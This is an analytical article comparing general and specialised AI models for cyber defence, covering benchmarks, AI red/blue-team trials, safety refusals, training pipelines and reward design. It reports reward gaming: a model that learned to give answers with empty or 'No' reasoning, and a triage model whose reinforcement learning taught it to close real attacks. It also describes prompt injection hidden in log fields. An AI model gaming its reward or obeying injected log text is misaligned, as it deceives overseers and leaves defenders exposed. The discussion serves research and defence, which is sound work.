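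The system gave two Anthropic models opposing roles. Claude Opus 4.8, as the blue team, read a public collection of research on software flaws and proposed rules for detecting attacks that use them. Mythos, as the red team, planned such attacks and ran them on a test network with the same security software as the Centre's real networks. It varied each attack to slip past the rule. The models then searched the telemetry from the attacks for what the rule had missed, strengthened the rule and tried again.

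In the Centre's most detailed example, the first version of a rule caught two of five variations, and the final version caught all five. The system also ran the rule on three days of data from real networks and got no false alarms. The rule would still miss an attacker who hid all further communication inside the original connection. The trial produced eight new rules in all. A user approved each test attack before it ran, and analysts reviewed the finished rules before they went into use.

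Three days is a short test. If false alarms come at random, a rule that averages one a day has about a 5% chance of producing none in three days. Opus and Mythos also come from the same developer, so Opus may fail to guard against the same attacks that Mythos fails to think of. The Centre reported no comparison with other models or a simpler harness, so its trial doesn't show how much of the success came from the models and how much from the harness.

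The trial partly answers Montenegro's objection. The system launched the attacks itself, so it could easily test every rule against a known answer. This turned a telemetry problem into something close to programming, which general models are good at. But the approach works best for attacks that somebody has already described, and research on software flaws won't produce a rule that detects the use of a stolen password.

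The Centre says parts of the system are already useful in its daily work, but it calls the trial a pilot. That is typical of the field. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

### Corma's likely replies

In its launch release, Corma dismissed both general AI and better tools without answering the case for either in detail. Its investors' arguments suggest three replies, about cost, speed and dependence on a supplier.

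Corma could cite Simbian's test as evidence that constant monitoring with a strong general model could be very expensive. Opus 4.6 found three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash at roughly 100 times the cost, or about 33 times the cost per finding. Vega limits this expense by sending bulk log analysis to cheaper Claude models and saving the strongest for confirmed alerts, but the strongest model then doesn't receive anything the cheaper ones miss.

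A small model trained well on telemetry would be most valuable at this first stage, so the reply on cost is fairly strong. But it doesn't show that Corma's model should do the whole job, because a customer could use the model to search the logs and pass anything suspicious to Claude or GPT.

Speed is a weaker argument for specialised models. A smaller model might well beat CLUE's three to four minutes, but it wouldn't shorten the log searches or the wait for a person's approval. Customers also may not want agents to act at full speed. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI advises organisations to start with read-only scans and alert reviews, and to keep people in charge of high-impact decisions. Extra speed helps most when a customer has already authorised the agent to act alone, for instance to close a suspicious session.

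Corma's best reply is that general models leave defenders dependent on the labs that make them. The labs now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee a place in Daybreak, according to OpenAI's guidance. Members of the Blue tier get relaxed safeguards on several general models, but the newest, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. The strongest model's safeguards could therefore block an investigation by a hospital on Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends. OpenAI will also withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface on 1 February 2027, a little over seven months after releasing the full version.

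Governments can cut off access too. In June a US export control directive suspended all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company announced. Mythos 5 was in use again by August, but a security team that relied on it to handle alerts would have needed a substitute immediately.

Companies that sell harnesses are also exposed to the labs' rules. OpenAI forbids them to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for customers unless they join its partner scheme, so it can influence which of them can offer the best model. But a company with a well-designed harness can replace Claude with GPT, or with an open-weight model on its own machines, and then test the system again. Corma's customers don't appear to have that option. They avoid the labs' rules but depend instead on Corma, which is itself short of computing capacity.

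## Whether general models are worse at defence than at attack

General models "are weak when it comes to defense", Pluda told Globes in November. This could mean that defence is harder for everyone, including people equally skilled at both, or that general models lack a defensive skill that human analysts have. A specialised model might supply the missing skill, but it would help much less if defence is hard for everyone. A model's low defence score is consistent with both explanations unless people have been tested on the same task.

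### Corma's simulations

Corma's evidence is an experiment described in its launch release. The company built simulated networks modelled on those of Fortune 500 organisations, including their dozens of security tools, and ran hundreds of simulations. A model such as GPT or Claude first played the attacker and planted a persistent threat, which lets an intruder stay in the network or return to it. The same model then had to find and remove the threat. According to Corma, AI attackers succeeded 88% of the time and AI defenders detected 12%.

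The attackers' 88% and the defenders' 12% add up to 100%, so Corma may have counted one result twice, by scoring a win for the attacker whenever the defender found nothing. If Corma instead scored the attack before the defender started work, the 88% is a separate measurement and the sum is a coincidence. Journalists read the release both ways. The Next Web wrote that attackers "won" 88%, as if in a contest, while CTech reported that attackers succeeded in 88% of the simulations and defenders detected 12% of the threats.

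The detection rate changes little whether the 12% is a share of planted threats or of all simulations. Suppose Corma ran 1,000 simulations and the attacker planted a threat in 880. If the defender detected 12% of the planted threats, it found about 106. Ynetnews' *Corma raises $60 million as AI gives cyberattackers a growing edge* describes the figure as 12% of cases, which could mean 120 detections, or 13.6% of the planted threats.

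If the figures describe a single contest, the experiment has no separate attack score and can't show that models attack better than they defend. It would show only that hiding something in a large network is easier than finding it, which is probably true for people too. Corma stressed that models failed to find threats they had planted themselves. That is less surprising if the defending model had no memory of the attack, because it then had to search the network like any other defender.

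Sequoia Capital gives a different figure for what seems to be the same experiment, or a very similar one. It says the defender failed to find a hidden backdoor 78% of the time, a 22% success rate that is nearly twice Corma's. If each figure came from 300 runs, chance alone would rarely make them differ by more than about 6 percentage points. Corma may have tested different models at different times, or backdoors may have been easier to find than the other threats it tested. One of the companies may have mistyped a digit. Neither the release nor Sequoia's essay explains the difference.

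The release names GPT and Claude but not their versions. It doesn't report false positives, so a model that flagged 500 harmless accounts before finding one real backdoor might count as a success. It also gives no score for human analysts or, most surprisingly, for Corma's own model, although the company already had the networks, the attacks and a way of scoring them. A score well above the general models' 12% would have been good advertising.

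### Searching without a clue

The benchmark Simbian released in April, which all 11 general models failed, is a better-documented test of defence. To build it, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (*Cyber Defense Benchmark*, 2026) took recordings of 106 real attack procedures, shifted the times and disguised the names, and combined the procedures into simulated campaigns. In each run, the model gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no questions or hints. It searches by writing database queries and has to submit the exact time of each malicious event.

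The paper reports tests of five models on 26 campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found them all in any run. Simbian then announced that the same model had detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. In MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, a tactic is the purpose a method serves, such as getting in or stealing passwords.

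Both figures can be right. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Opus 4.6 had a coverage score of 0.46 and found 4.49% of the flags in the enlarged test of 11 models and more than 880 runs. The move from 3.8% to 4.49% probably reflects the additional runs. The 46% is an average per tactic, which gives every tactic equal weight, however many records it leaves. In a hypothetical campaign with two tactics, one leaves 100 malicious records, and the model finds 90 of them. The other leaves 9,000, and the model finds 180, or 2%. The average per tactic is 46%, but the model has found only 270 of 9,100 records, about 3%.

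The 46% is the better guide to whether a model would notice an intruder, because a single record can be enough to raise the alarm. The lower figure matters more afterwards, when the team has to find everything the intruder touched. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that Kumar, Simbian's chief executive, called it shocking that the best model "could only score 4.49%", but that number alone makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it was.

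Opus 4.6 still failed Simbian's test, which required at least 50% recall on every tactic. In the paper, Opus reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none. Security Today (2026) reported that Opus scored 63% on its best tactic. An intruder who mostly used the other eight tactics would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

The failure is harder to interpret because Chona and colleagues derived Simbian's answer key from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a widely shared format. A conventional program running those rules would find nearly every event on the key, and a model gets no credit for finding a malicious event that the rules miss. The low scores show that a model starting without alerts misses many events that ordinary rules catch. That is a real weakness, but a security operations centre would normally run such rules and give the model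 their alerts.

Each hunt also had a tight limit of 50 queries, and some models treated the hunt as finished before using them all, according to Black Hat MEA. A harness can prevent early stopping, which is part of Simbian's argument for the one it sells. The benchmark has no attack tasks, so it can't show by itself that the same models do better at attack.

### Answering questions about a known attack

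In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested the same models on attack and defence in the same simple harness, changing only the tools. Singer had earlier led Cisco's work on a specialised model. For attack, they used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which the model has to break into or decode something to obtain a hidden string. For defence, they used a public exercise from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. The exercise has 31 questions, worth 10,300 points in total, about a website defacement and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. A wrong answer reveals a hint and reduces the points available. The team ran every puzzle and question three times.

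General models did very well on the defence questions. The table also shows the results of a check in which models answered without logs, web search or any other tools. In one version they received the answers to earlier questions in the investigation, as they had for 23 of the 31 questions in the full test, and in the other they received only the question.

| Model | Attack puzzles solved | Defence points, with tools | No tools, earlier answers given | No tools, question only |
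|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% |

Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone, very likely because it had seen the answers in training. Splunk published the exercise in 2017, and participants have written about it since. The model's 93.9% score is therefore poor evidence of skill at investigating.

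Fable 5 provides much better evidence. It scored 19.9% with the earlier answers but no tools, and 88.4% with tools, so the logs and other tools added 68.5 of the 80.1 points it was missing. Leaked answers may still have helped, because a model that can't recall an answer may recognise it in the logs, but they probably don't account for most of Fable's score.

The attack and defence scores are not on a common scale. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the attack puzzles and earned 81.0% of the defence points, but this does not show that it is worse at defence, because harder puzzles or easier defence questions could reverse the order.

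More useful evidence comes from late July, when the team ran ten models on both tests, from small ones such as GLM 4.7 Flash to strong ones such as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Their attack and defence scores have a correlation of about 0.93, where 1 would mean that they rise exactly in step. Among the seven strongest attackers, the correlation is still about 0.80. This supports the labs' view that general models get better at defence as they get better at attack, at least for questions of this kind. But better models may also remember more leaked answers, so the true relationship could be weaker.

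All three GPT-5.6 models scored 12 to 15 percentage points lower on the defence questions when the team reran them later in July. By then OpenAI had verified the team's account, but the date and possibly the software behind the service had also changed, and the team doesn't attribute the drop to any one of these. A ten-point gap between two models in the table is therefore not enough reason for a hospital to choose one over the other.

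### What more money buys

Kassianik and colleagues also examined whether extra spending helps attackers more than defenders. From completed runs, they calculated what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per puzzle or question instead of $2.10. The higher limit raised Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4% on the attack puzzles, but only from 91.3% to 93.9% on the defence questions. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, gained 10.3 percentage points in attack and nothing in defence.

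According to the paper, investigation depends less on budget size than on disciplined use of tools. Extra money often paid for more searches after the model had overlooked the important field or skipped a check. Opus 4.8 got the best score with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 added 488 calls and raised its score by less than one point.

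This pattern would help Corma's case if it held generally, because an attacker could buy better results and a defender could not. But Opus had only 8.7 points left to gain in defence. It gained 2.6 of them, or 30%, compared with 42% of the missing points in attack. GPT-5.5 gained 31% of the missing points in attack and 27% in defence. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a large difference, and some of its longest investigations hit a message limit, which may have lowered its score.

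In Simbian's unguided hunts, GPT-5 found 2.24% of the flags for about $1 a run, and Opus 4.6 found twice as many for about $18, according to Black Hat MEA. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how either would perform with a larger budget.

### Refusals

Fable 5 scored zero in attack because Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 117 of its attempts at the puzzles before it used any tools, so the score doesn't measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 times, Terra 39 and Luna 10. Refusals were rare on the defence questions. Fable had 5 in 93 attempts, Opus 4.8 had 2 and the GPT-5.6 models had none.

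Pluda told Fortune in August that the most popular AI models are trained to carry out attacks, not to defend. Fable 5's behaviour is evidence against taking this literally, because the version available to ordinary accounts will investigate an attack but refuses to carry one out.

Safeguards keep models from showing much of their ability to attack. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Sol again after OpenAI had verified their account, it solved 87.2% of the attack puzzles. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which criminals can download, had solved 86.4% without a single refusal. Attack scores from models with their normal safeguards therefore understate the threat to defenders. The models in Corma's simulations can't have refused often if 88% of their attacks succeeded, so the company must have had special access or used models with weaker safeguards.

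Even rare refusals can interrupt defensive work. If each of 31 questions independently had a 5-in-93 chance of being refused, an investigator would meet at least one refusal about 82% of the time. Real refusals probably cluster around particular material, such as malware. The Splunk exercise doesn't involve the fresh attack code that blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in, so the refusal rate in a serious incident could be much higher.

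### Attackers and defenders on the same machines

Only one of these experiments set general models against each other in live attack and defence and published its full results. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a commercial hacking platform. Each team used one Claude Sonnet 4 agent to defend a machine and another to attack an identical one. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent began with only its target's network address.

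The attackers got in 13 times out of 46 (28.3%), while the defenders fixed at least one flaw 25 times (54.3%), so defence was clearly ahead on this measure. But many defenders damaged their own services, for example by changing login settings unrelated to the flaw or applying a fix that stopped a program from working. Only 11 of the 46 (23.9%) fixed a flaw and kept every service running throughout, and 7 (15.2%) did both with no attacker getting in.

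Neither of these stricter scores differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but 46 attempts are too few to detect a moderate difference. Under the strictest definition of defence, the results are compatible with anything from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defence to a lead of about 30 points for attack.

Unlike a contestant in a game, a real defender has a duty to keep services running. A hospital could stop every intruder by switching off its network, but that would also disrupt its services. Attackers rarely have such a duty, which makes defence harder for both people and models.

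The matches support Corma's claim less directly than Simbian's test does. The defenders mostly looked for weaknesses and fixed them, and Corma's definition of defence excludes at least the software part of that work. The defenders did not have to search weeks of logs for an intruder. The matches also used Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, and people sometimes had to redirect its agents when they got stuck.

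### Recognising an attack in the logs

Two benchmarks from mid-2026 help show where investigations go wrong. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on short stretches of computer logs from 51 scenarios. Some contained an attack and others only ordinary work. The models had to sort alerts and find specific activity, such as data theft or an intruder's move from one machine to another.

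In the scenarios drawn from a large public dataset, all five models recognised all five attacks in the alert-sorting task, but their false-alarm rates differed widely. GPT-5 flagged 12 of 145 harmless log excerpts (8%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 (80%), so Gemini's perfect recall is of very little use.

Even GPT-5's rate would be a problem in a real network. If one in 1,000 pieces of log contained an attack, GPT-5 would raise about 83 false alarms for every real one. The models were much worse at finding moves between machines. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 7 of 19, and GPT-5 found 1. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, which weakens the labs' argument about general ability, though several of these comparisons rest on five attacks or fewer.

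*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a later stage of the work, in which the model has to reconstruct an attack step by step and support each step with log records. Each of its 23 recorded cases has three versions: one with only the core evidence, one with some harmless activity added, and one with a much wider selection of the original logs. Comparing them shows the effect of adding more logs while the attack stays the same.

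In the longest attacks, GPT-5.5 came across evidence for 94% of the steps in the clean logs, 85% with some harmless activity added, and 72% in the widest selection of logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 89% to 65% and then 53%. As Corma says, more irrelevant records made the evidence harder to find, but GPT-5.5 still came across most of it. A search tool helped by automatically fetching neighbouring records and others with the same account or machine.

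The models could find a record without understanding it. The best of the six got only 39.6% of the 849 steps right without an earlier mistake. Liu and colleagues found that small models often failed to use evidence they had already seen, while larger ones had more trouble putting it in the right order. In the payroll case, a model might find both the Singapore login and the new maintenance account but fail to work out that one led to the other, a problem that better searching alone wouldn't fix.

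### The attack side in December 2026

The newest attack result is far ahead of anything in these tests. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for attack tests. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run without human help, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier, never succeeded.

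The institute ran the models without safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. More importantly for the comparison with defence, nobody was defending the network, so the models could use noisy methods, fail repeatedly and leave traces without anyone responding. The result shows that general models can now find their way through a well-protected network, but not that they could do it unnoticed.

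RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for attack tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve nearly every test on passive systems. Adding active defenders would make the tests much more complex and expensive. But without them, a high attack score and a low defence score come from separate tasks, and neither shows what would happen if an attacker and a defender faced each other.

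The budgets were also very different. A $168 attack costs about nine times as much as one of Simbian's hunts with Opus 4.6 and 80 times the limit for a question in the Splunk exercise. Nobody has published a comparable defence test with GPT-6 Astra and a budget of that size. Corma's DefenseBench V5 result came without scores, so it can't be used for this comparison.

### Why the results disagree

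Opus 4.6 found less than 5% of the malicious events in Simbian's logs, and about two months later Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in Splunk's exercise. The models are too close in age for progress alone to explain the difference. Most of it probably comes from how much the questions reveal. Splunk's question about which address attacked a website reveals that an attack took place, what kind it was and that the logs contain the answer. In Simbian's test, the model has to work out all of that. In the payroll case, Splunk's approach would be like asking where the clerk's account logged in from at 17:40, and Simbian's would be like asking whether anyone has broken in.

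The answers to earlier questions seem to have mattered less. Opus 4.8 earned 96.3% of the points on the eight questions for which it received no earlier answers, slightly more than on the rest. Either the question itself gave enough guidance or the model already knew the answer. Leakage inflates Opus's score in particular, but Fable's results suggest that a strong model would still do well on new questions of the same kind.

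Differences in scoring explain much of the remaining confusion. The same performance by Opus 4.6 was scored at both 4.49% and 46%, and the same defenders in Balassone and colleagues' matches scored either 54.3% or 15.2%, depending on the scoring method. In both cases, a company that wants to show that general models can't defend can cite the lower figure, and a lab that wants to show they can defend can cite the higher one.

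The age of the models also matters, though it is hard to say how much. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests models with guided questions about attacks recorded in 57 tables of Microsoft security logs. The best score was 0.368 out of 1 in an early version of the paper, as quoted in SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, and is 0.606 in the current version. Newer models are probably the reason, though the test settings may also have changed. Models could have improved just as quickly at unguided searching since April without anyone having published the result.

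There is some sign that defence hasn't caught up. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo et al., 2026), published in September, introduced a benchmark in which agents reconstruct attacks from long logs with no prior clues, and reported that advanced systems still struggle with it. Together with Simbian's results, this is fairly good evidence that general models are weak at threat hunting when they have little help, though the evidence that they are weak at investigating an alert is poor. These results don't yet show how people would do on the same hunts, so the models may struggle mostly because the task is hard.

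### A test that would settle it

The deciding test would have current models and human teams both attack and defend the same network, which would have to be new and private so that it couldn't be in any model's training data. The attackers would try to steal something without being detected. The defenders would have to find and remove them without a hint, while keeping the company's services running. Both sides would need similar budgets, with the models' safeguards relaxed, and the organisers would have to publish the exact model versions.

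Some of the test networks should contain no intruder. Simbian's hunts and the Splunk exercise always include an attack, so a model that always assumes there is one is always right. A real analyst spends most days on a network where nothing has happened. Only runs without an intruder would show how often an agent mistakes an employee's innocent activity for an attack.

The human scores would show which meaning of Pluda's claim is right. Suppose a general model finds 12% of the intruders, and experienced analysts with the same tools and time find 15%. Then defence is hard for people too, and general models are nearly as good at it as they are. But if the analysts find 60%, and the same model matches human attackers, then the model lacks a defensive skill that people have, and Corma is right that general models are worse at defence than at attack.

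To find out whether a new model is the remedy, the organisers would need to run a general model in the simple loop, the same model in a good harness, and Corma's model in that harness. About 220 runs of each would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 12% from one of 22% with reasonable confidence.

Parts of this test already exist. Anthropic has entered Claude in cyber competitions. In one established contest, the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams defend vulnerable networks against live attackers, which would provide both the human comparison and the active opponent. Corma has simulated networks and says it has run hundreds of attacks in them. It could add its own model, a team of analysts and some networks without an intruder, and let an outside group check the scores.

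## How a defensive model can be trained and whether specialised training pays

A company that wants its own defensive model can train one from scratch or start with a model that someone else has trained. The later stages of training are usually the same either way, and each stage needs a different kind of data.

### From raw text to simulated networks

A model pretrained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it has to learn language, code and general knowledge before it can learn about intruders. This takes trillions of tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, and the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, took roughly 1.5 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $3 million to $4.5 million, so Corma could afford to pretrain a small model, but almost certainly not one that rivals the largest general models.

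Continued pretraining is far cheaper. The developer takes an open-weight model and keeps training it to predict the next token, using text from one field. Cisco made its specialised model, Foundation-Sec-8B, this way from the small Llama 3.1 model. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that Cisco selected web pages about security and removed near-duplicates and poor-quality pages. Cisco first announced that the resulting dataset had 5 billion tokens, but its later technical report gives 8 billion. Either figure is less than a thousandth of what Meta used. At the same prices, the computing for one pass through the data would cost a couple of thousand dollars, though staff, data and failed attempts would cost much more.

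More training text isn't always better. Mayoral-Vilches cites one team whose 70-billion-parameter Llama, adapted with only 126 million carefully chosen words, outperformed specialised models trained on about 20 times as much. But a model trained this way on web pages about attacks can learn the vocabulary of security with very little exposure to telemetry, such as logs of attacks.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples. In the payroll case, an example might contain the alert and the searches so far, followed by an expert's next search or verdict. Such records are scarce. Over fourteen months, the robotics security company Alias Robotics collected 230,935 logs of people using AI models for security work. An automatic classifier labelled 36.4% of the prompts as offensive and only 4.4% as defensive.

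Developers therefore often get a general model to write the training examples. Cisco used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce about two million of them for Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). So the specialised model learned much of its reasoning from a general one. Just over a quarter of the examples concerned security, and about a third were mathematics and coding problems.

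Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Mayoral-Vilches describes tests in 16 environments in which models trained on recorded sessions got much worse after small changes to the way their tools accepted commands. That matters to a company whose agents have to work with each customer's own tools. In another experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 54,928 artificial security examples made it much more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Its score for resisting these attacks fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Models that read logs are especially exposed, because an intruder can often choose a username or file name that ends up in the log.

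Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. Cisco had the model write five answers to each task, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The training method, GRPO, then adjusted the model's parameters to make the better-than-average answers more likely. If all five answers are wrong, none is better than average, and the task doesn't improve the model. At a success rate of 12%, the detection rate Corma reported for general models, all five would fail 53% of the time. Training on good worked examples first raises the success rate, so fewer tasks are wasted.

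The same method can train a model on a simulated network. *Advancing LLM-Based Security Automation with Customized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a system that does this with an open-weight Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. The model receives a description of an attack and a list of available tools, then writes several defence plans. Software tests the plans in parallel simulated battles, and the outcome of each battle determines that plan's reward.

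*Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a language model only during training. The model flags which machines need attention, and software converts those flags into bonus rewards for a separate defending program. The trained defender runs without a language model, which should make it cheap to run, but it can't read a Slack message about planned maintenance as Claude can.

Few researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach a model how to investigate. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) trains a model to choose its next question when it sorts alerts about floods of malicious traffic, and notes that developers generally don't train this skill. If Corma does this at the scale Sequoia Capital describes, it is ahead of most published work, and outsiders have little basis for predicting how well it will succeed. The large labs may be close behind. Anthropic has advertised for engineers for a cybersecurity reinforcement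 learning team that works on secure coding, fixing flaws and "other areas of defensive cybersecurity".

### What "from scratch" could mean

Globes reported that Corma builds its models "from scratch" and named DeepSeek among the developers whose models Corma does not use. The Hebrew version, *יוניקורן חדש* ("New unicorn"), also names DeepSeek in this context. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and train them further, this suggests that Corma did not start from an open-weight model, but neither article says that it used none at all.

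Sequoia's account of the pipeline covers only the reinforcement learning in simulated networks and doesn't mention pretraining. Sequoia calls the result a foundation model, but it uses that term loosely. Its *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* calls the coding model Composer a "specialized foundation model", although Cursor built it by training an open-source model further.

Cursor's reasons would apply to Corma too. A model's parameters can hold only so much, and devoting them all to one job can make a small model better and cheaper at it. Cursor also got Composer to users quickly by starting from an existing model. It built Composer 2.5 on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and planned to pretrain a larger successor from scratch, according to AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for developers. A young company might sensibly start with an existing model too, and use its first customers'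 work to find out what the more expensive model should learn.

Corma hasn't disclosed the number of tokens in its training data, which would nearly settle how it built its model. Trillions would point to pretraining from scratch, and a few billion to starting from an existing model. It also hasn't disclosed how many simulated networks it uses, how much they differ, who plays the attacker or how it calculates the reward.

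The CybersecTools product directory is a weak source, but its entry *Corma AI Workforce* lists an on-premises version and post-training on a customer's own security data. If the entry is right, some customers can keep their data in-house, and "learning the environment" can involve changes to the model itself as well as notes in the harness.

### Whether security has a clean reward

Sequoia compares security to chess and Go, where reinforcement learning and self-play have produced programs far better than any person. It says that the contest between attacker and defender also has "a clean reward", because the defender either was breached or wasn't, and that a trainer can run as many rounds as it likes.

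In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules decide who has won, whereas a defender sees only what the logs record and may not learn the result for months. Sequoia's own essay describes a customer whose security team missed an active attacker for 52 days. Chess is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, but a defender can lose a great deal without any attacker gaining, for example when a hospital locks out its own surgeons by mistake.

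A simulation removes the uncertainty about who won, because the trainer controls the attacker and can record everything it does. Sequoia's claim is therefore much more reasonable for training than for real networks. But the trainer still has to decide what to reward. A simple formula for a defender might be:

R = 100T − F − 20D − C

T is the number of real threats found, F is the number of false alarms, D is the hours of lost service that the defender's own actions caused, and C is the computing cost in dollars. The weights and the five days in the table are invented. The last column shows a reward of 1 if there was no breach and 0 if there was one.

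| What the defender does | T | F | D | C | R | "No breach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and removes both intruders | 2 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 130 | 1 |
| Finds one of two intruders | 1 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 75 | 0 |
| Switches off the network, shutting out two intruders | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | −480 | 1 |
| Ignores two intruders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing on a day without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

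The "no breach" reward gives the same full score to excellent work, a day-long shutdown, and doing nothing on a quiet day. It therefore doesn't favour investigating over switching everything off, and the shutdown is much easier to learn. Quiet days are also useless for training with GRPO, because every attempt gets the same score. Other methods might reinforce whatever the model happened to do.

The fuller reward gives a better ranking of the defenders, but a defender that ignores two intruders still gets the same score as one that does nothing when there are no intruders. Subtracting 100 points for each missed threat would correct that.

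The weights also cause problems. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a study in which security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01%, or one in 10,000, came from true attacks. Over 10,000 alerts, a model that finds the one real attack but raises 250 false alarms scores −150, while a model that closes every alert scores −100, so the training would favour closing everything. If the trainer makes a threat worth 10,000 points instead, flagging every alert scores +1 and closing them all scores −10,000, so the model may learn to flag far too much.

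*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a result that looks much like the first of these failures. Its researchers trained a small model on labelled alerts, then tested it on 83 attacks of types left out of the training. The worst mistake was closing a real attack as harmless.

| Model | Unfamiliar attacks wrongly closed |
|---|---|
| Small model without security training | 100% |
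| General model, reached over the internet | 54% |
| Small model after supervised fine-tuning | 37% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning as well | 86% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped even with unfamiliar attacks, but reinforcement learning then undid most of the gain. Results after reinforcement learning ranged from 57% to 86% over three runs, and even the best run was slightly worse than the general model. This may have happened because most training alerts were harmless, so closing an alert usually earned the reward. A second pass through the labelled examples produced a far safer model.

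Cisco ran into a different problem. Its program checked only the final answer, and the model learned to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". Yang and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. Reasoning matters in a SOC because an analyst may need to check it before approving a lockout. But the penalty tests only the form of the reasoning, so a model could still avoid it by writing plausible reasoning that played no part in its answer.

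Attack is easier to score than defence, but it still takes more than one signal. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) argues that rewarding a model for crashing a program is too crude, and that the trainer also needs an executable proof and a way to tell new flaws from ones the model has already found.

A reward can make damaging actions rarer, but it can't rule them out. *PocketAgents* (2026) argues that letting a model operate enforcement tools directly is unsafe, and that software should reject any proposed action that the observed telemetry doesn't support. The harness should make this check however well the model has been trained.

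### From a simulated network to a real one

Skill in simulation should carry over best when the simulated network behaves like the customer's. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security testing company Horizon3.ai, tested how hard this is to achieve even with eight computers. They installed Microsoft Defender, a commercial product that detects and blocks attacks, and let an AI agent choose some of its settings. Horizon3.ai's automated attacker then tried to break in, and the agent used the results to revise them. They ran four trials each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B.

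The rules the agents chose accounted for only 1.8% of the recorded blocks in Claude's trials and 0.7% in the Cisco model's. Almost all the others came from Defender's own AI, which the agents didn't control. In the last pair of trials, Defender recorded 926 blocks in one attack with the Cisco agent, which changed nothing, and 42 blocks in two attacks with Claude's agent, which switched on three protections. A reward based on the number of blocks would have favoured the Cisco agent.

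Defender also changed during the experiment. In two tests two days apart, with the same settings and none of the agents' rules in place, its automatic blocks rose from 111 to 991. A simulator that models a security product as a fixed set of rules would not reproduce this change. Prinos and Brush later reduced the carry-over between trials by clearing old alerts and risk scores, but some drift remained.

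The logs were also incomplete. Microsoft reports certain blocks only once an hour for each process, so one record can represent many events. A model trained on complete simulated logs might learn that no record means no event, and then make that mistake in a customer's network. Experiments are also more limited on real networks, where Microsoft recommends monitoring a new rule for 30 days before enforcing it. A simulated defender can try a rule and restart the simulation if the rule breaks the network.

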